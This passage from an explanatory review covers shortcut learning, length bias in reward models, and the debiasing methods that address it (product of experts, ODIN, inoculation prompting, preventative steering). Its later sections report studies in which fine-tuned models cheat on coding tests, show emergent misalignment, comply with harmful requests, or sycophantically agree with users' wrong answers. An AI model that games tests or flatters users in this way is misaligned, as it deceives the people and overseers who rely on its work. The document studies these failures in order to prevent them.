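where *N* is the number of training examples. A short, inaccurate rule is cheapest when *N* is small, and a long, accurate one when *N* is large. Take three made-up rules for recognizing birds:

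| Rule | Length in bits | Extra bits per label | Cheapest when *N* is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background color | 1,000 | 0.3 | below 20,000 |
| Shape of the bird | 5,000 | 0.1 | 20,000 to 200,000 |
| Shape, plus details that reveal where each photo was taken | 25,000 | 0 | above 200,000 |

Only the middle rule is reliable in new places. More data first helps, by making the background no longer worth using as a shortcut, and then hurts, by making the photo locations worth learning. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digit images with an easy color cue and a set of watermarks that a network had to memorize. The networks switched between kinds of features in the order the theory predicts.

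A weak model would help in the first range and could do harm in the last, where it might learn the bird's shape but not the photo locations. The product would then discourage the main model from using shape, leaving the unreliable details as the best remaining way to predict the label.

Other recent work shows that how easy a feature is to learn depends on the setting. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that a network learns the spurious feature faster than the real one early in training, but only for a simplified model of data and under a condition that makes the spurious feature the simpler one. In *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), the same spurious pixel was easy or hard to learn depending on its brightness. When the pixel was faint, the digit was the more dominant feature, and ordinary gradient descent's preference for simple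 features helped. When the pixel was bright, that preference hurt, and Muon, an optimizer that learns features at more even rates, did better.

A network's design also affects which shortcuts it learns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of a digit and a photo, either of which predicted the label. A standard network used only the digit, but changing its activation function, the formula applied to each unit's output, could make it rely more on the photo than the digit. A weak model with a different design from the main model may therefore learn different shortcuts. For natural images, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) finds that existing definitions of simplicity don't clearly explain what makes a feature easy to learn, so it is hard to tell in advance whether the assumption holds for a new dataset.

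## Use in reward models and language-model fine-tuning

Developers train a reward model to score a chatbot's answers, using pairs of answers in which people have marked the one they prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly.

People often prefer the longer of two answers, either because it contains more or because it only looks more thorough. Length therefore predicts the preference label, much as the word "not" predicts the contradiction label in NLI. A reward model can learn to give long answers high scores, and a chatbot trained on those scores becomes wordier without becoming more helpful.

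### Preferences as labels

If a reward model gives answers A and B the scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), its probability that people prefer A is

*p*(A) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

where σ is the sigmoid function. This is a classifier with two labels, so a product of experts carries over directly. With a bias-only model that gives the scores *b*(A) and *b*(B), the combined probability is

*c*(A) = σ(*r*(A) + *b*(A) − *r*(B) − *b*(B))

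As in residual fitting, adding the scores multiplies the probabilities.

If people prefer the longer answer in 66 of 100 pairs, ordinary training pushes a main model that has learned nothing yet toward rewarding length. When the main model is combined with a bias-only model that is given only the lengths and correctly assigns the longer answer a probability of 0.66, the pushes toward and away from rewarding length cancel, as they did for "not" in NLI.

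### A product with a length-biased expert

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) applied a product of experts to reward models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter main expert together with a 560-million-parameter biased expert, then discarded the biased expert before training the chatbot. Their published formula takes the logarithm of each reward, but rewards can be negative, so the exact form of their product is uncertain.

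The biased expert receives the whole prompt and answer. Its small size, higher learning rate and the random noise added to its input push it toward simple patterns. The noise blurs the meaning of each token but leaves the number of tokens unchanged. None of these choices targets length specifically, so the biased expert is closer to the weak models of the previous section than to a true bias-only model.

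It is hard to tell how much the biased expert learned besides length. In one comparison, it agreed with about 66.6% of human preferences, and the main expert agreed with 67.5%. Always choosing the longer answer would probably score much lower, since *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that people preferred the longer answer in 58% of test pairs from a version of the same dataset. But in a separate comparison of model sizes, a biased expert with 560 million parameters reached only 56.4%, and the main expert only 57.1%.

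The product barely changed reward accuracy, which was 66.9% with ordinary training, but it had more effect on the length of the chatbots' answers. The table shows the average length of three chatbots' answers to Anthropic's "helpful and harmless" prompts, before and after reinforcement learning, and the rank correlation between reward and length.

| Chatbot | Length before | Length, ordinary reward model | Length, main expert | Correlation, ordinary → main expert |
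|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 | 0.39 → 0.24 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 | 0.26 → 0.24 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 | 0.18 → 0.14 |

Shen and colleagues do not give the unit for answer length, but some averages exceed their limit of 512 tokens per answer, so the unit is probably characters. Only Alpaca's answers became much longer with the ordinary reward model, and using the main expert instead prevented over half of that increase. In a small human evaluation, Alpaca trained with the main expert won 57.5% of comparisons against Alpaca trained with the ordinary reward model, counting ties as half a win. Two automated judges, GPT-4 and AlpacaFarm, gave it similar win rates of 59.6% and 61.4%. These win rates measure overall preference, so they do not show whether any bias besides length changed.

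### Modeling length explicitly

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to human preferences, and only the quality output goes on to train the chatbot. Because the two scores add, this too has the form of a product of experts. However, both outputs draw on the same internal features, so something has to keep length out of the quality score. Two extra loss terms do this:

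|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

and a penalty on overlap between the weights of the two outputs. The first lowers the quality score's correlation with length and raises the length score's.

Zhao and colleagues first train an ordinary reward model, then fit a small network to predict its scores from only the number of tokens in the answer. Next, they train the reward model on human preferences, penalizing correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions, and update the two models in turn. Like the bias-only model in a product of experts, the small network receives only the biased feature, here length, as input. But it predicts the reward model's scores instead of the human label, and its predictions are used in a penalty term instead of being multiplied with the main model's predictions.

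In the fitted curve, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore correct too little for short answers or too much for long ones.

The table gives the percentage of human preferences each reward model predicted correctly, split by whether people preferred the longer or shorter answer.

| Source and base model | Reward model | Longer preferred | Shorter preferred | All |
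|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN*, Vicuna-7B | Ordinary | 86.8 | 39.3 | 70.1 |
| | ODIN | 82.4 | 45.4 | 69.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 80.7 | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| | ODIN | 78.6 | 59.5 | 70.1 |
| | Fitted length curve | 73.6 | 65.7 | 69.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues, Gemma2-9B | Ordinary | 80.9 | 47.6 | 66.4 |
| | ODIN | 76.8 | 56.7 | 67.8 |
| | Fitted length curve | 69.1 | 66.4 | 67.3 |

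Overall accuracy hardly changes, because losses on one group offset gains on the other. On Vicuna, ODIN lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.45 to −0.03, yet accuracy on the two groups still differs by 37 points. One possible reason is that the correlation pools answers to different prompts, whereas each preference compares two answers to the same prompt. A better answer may also be easier to recognize when it is longer, because it contains more.

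The fitted curve nearly eliminates the gap on Gemma. Zhao and colleagues also used their Qwen reward model with the fitted curve to relabel preference pairs, then trained a chatbot on them. Its answers averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 for a chatbot trained using the ordinary reward model. After a correction for GPT-4's length bias, GPT-4 preferred the chatbot's answers to those of the untuned version 62.2% of the time, compared with 58.6% using the ordinary reward model.

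Equal accuracy is not necessarily the right target. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often have good reason to prefer a detailed answer, and some prompts ask for one. Like negation in NLI, length is partly a bias and partly a real signal, and a model given only length cannot separate the two.

Other methods remove less of the correlation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports that the correlation fell from 0.533 to 0.468 on another benchmark, though 0.468 was still the lowest value among the methods it compared.

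### What happens to other biases

Newer reward models can have the opposite bias, against long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with an incorrect answer, a correct answer and a wordier version of the correct answer. An older model favored the wordy correct answer. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove length bias, chose the incorrect answer more often when the correct one was wordy.

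Fein and colleagues reduced length bias by finding and removing a direction in the reward model's activations that separates wordy answers from concise ones. The same approach failed for sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user. The reward models preferred a user's incorrect suggestion 24% to 63% of the time on questions they otherwise got right. Removing the direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

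Suppressing length can also make another bias worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty for each token, using four random seeds per setting. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
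| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalizing length discourages hedging, and that reward models score confident answers higher. Neither multiple-choice accuracy nor sycophancy changed by a statistically significant amount. The penalty would therefore have looked successful if only length and multiple-choice accuracy had been measured.

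This resembles the switch to hidden biases in classifiers, although a penalty per token is cruder than a product of experts and may have different side effects. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an over-correction, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome depends partly on which chatbot is trained with the reward model. They therefore recommend using the corrected reward model to train a chatbot or select answers, then measuring at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to rule out substitution, and none whose evaluation measured confidence in this way.

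### Inoculation prompting

Some recent fine-tuning methods also add something during training to account for an unwanted pattern, then remove it afterward. Two groups proposed one such method, inoculation prompting, in October 2025 in separate papers, both titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025; Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025). The method adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to each training prompt, leaves the answers unchanged, and drops the instruction at test time.

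Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model kept both habits on unrelated prompts. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals, it later answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

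They also tested emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this on three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. The instruction had to describe the behavior, since a similar one that mentioned writing code but not the flaws in it had no such effect.

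Wichers and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the dataset-bias setting. They trained Llama 3 8B to score the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mention ambiance always score 3 or 4 and all others score 0 to 2. The test data reversed the pattern. They recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bias by telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher sentiment. Instructions that named an irrelevant category, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

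Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behavior before training usually prevented it better. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other tests. Developers can use this to choose an instruction, but the method fails if the model ignores or refuses the instruction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out emergent misalignment before training, possibly because the original model rejects harmful requests.

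The evidence on untargeted traits is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that models inoculated against emergent misalignment did about as well as other fine-tuned models on general tests of instruction-following and alignment. But inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it use capitals less, though this did not happen with a smaller Qwen model.

Wichers and colleagues found a clearer failure with sycophancy. They trained a model on examples of it praising users for correct solutions to math problems, which also teaches it to agree with incorrect ones. Instructions to praise the user reduced later praise, but most of them left agreement with wrong answers unchanged or increased it. Instructions to behave as if the user was correct reduced this agreement, but changing "behave" to "respond" in one of them removed much of the benefit.

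Inoculation can also make a model more likely to misbehave on request. After training on code that cheats its tests, an inoculated Qwen 2.5 model cheated more when told to than the same model trained without inoculation. It also complied with more harmful requests in general, though other models showed no such increase in general compliance.

### Steering during training

Steering changes a model's activations instead of its prompt. A steering vector is a direction in the activations that corresponds to some behavior. Researchers find it by comparing examples with and without that behavior, and adding it to the activations makes the behavior more likely. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies this to character traits, mainly malice, sycophancy and hallucination.

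Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterward. The reasoning is probably the same as for inoculation: if the vector already produces the trait, the training data put less pressure on the model's weights to produce it. Finding a vector requires only a description of the trait, and *Persona vectors* also includes experiments with politeness, apathy, humor and optimism. Vectors for different traits may overlap, so steering against sycophancy, for example, calls for measuring the other traits too.

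Steering during training can also instill a behavior. *VSPO* (2026) uses steering in reinforcement learning to vary a model's answers, so that the model can learn the desired behavior more durably.

### How these methods differ from a product of experts

Inoculation and preventative steering resemble a product of experts in that a source of the unwanted pattern is present during training and absent at test time. But here the source is an instruction (in inoculation) or a vector (in preventative steering) that changes the computation inside the model. Neither method uses a separate model to predict the label or divides one set of probabilities by another.

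With a frozen bias-only model, the training loss determines what the ideal main model should predict on its own. Inoculation instead applies the loss only to answers given with the instruction present, so a model that behaves the same way without the instruction would fit the training data just as well. The benefit therefore depends on how the model generalizes, which may be why small changes to the instruction's wording matter so much.

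The same dependence lets inoculation work where a product of experts cannot. In the restaurant data, whether a review mentions ambiance determines whether its score is high or low. An accurate bias-only model would predict this perfectly, so the main model would get no training signal for telling positive reviews from negative ones. The inoculated model could still tell them apart, probably because Llama had learned in pretraining to recognize praise and complaints.

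An inoculated model also retains the unwanted behavior. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts, including ones about writing code, still elicited emergent misalignment at test time. By contrast, discarding a bias-only model permanently removes its predictions, although the main model may still represent the biased feature, as the NLI probing results showed.
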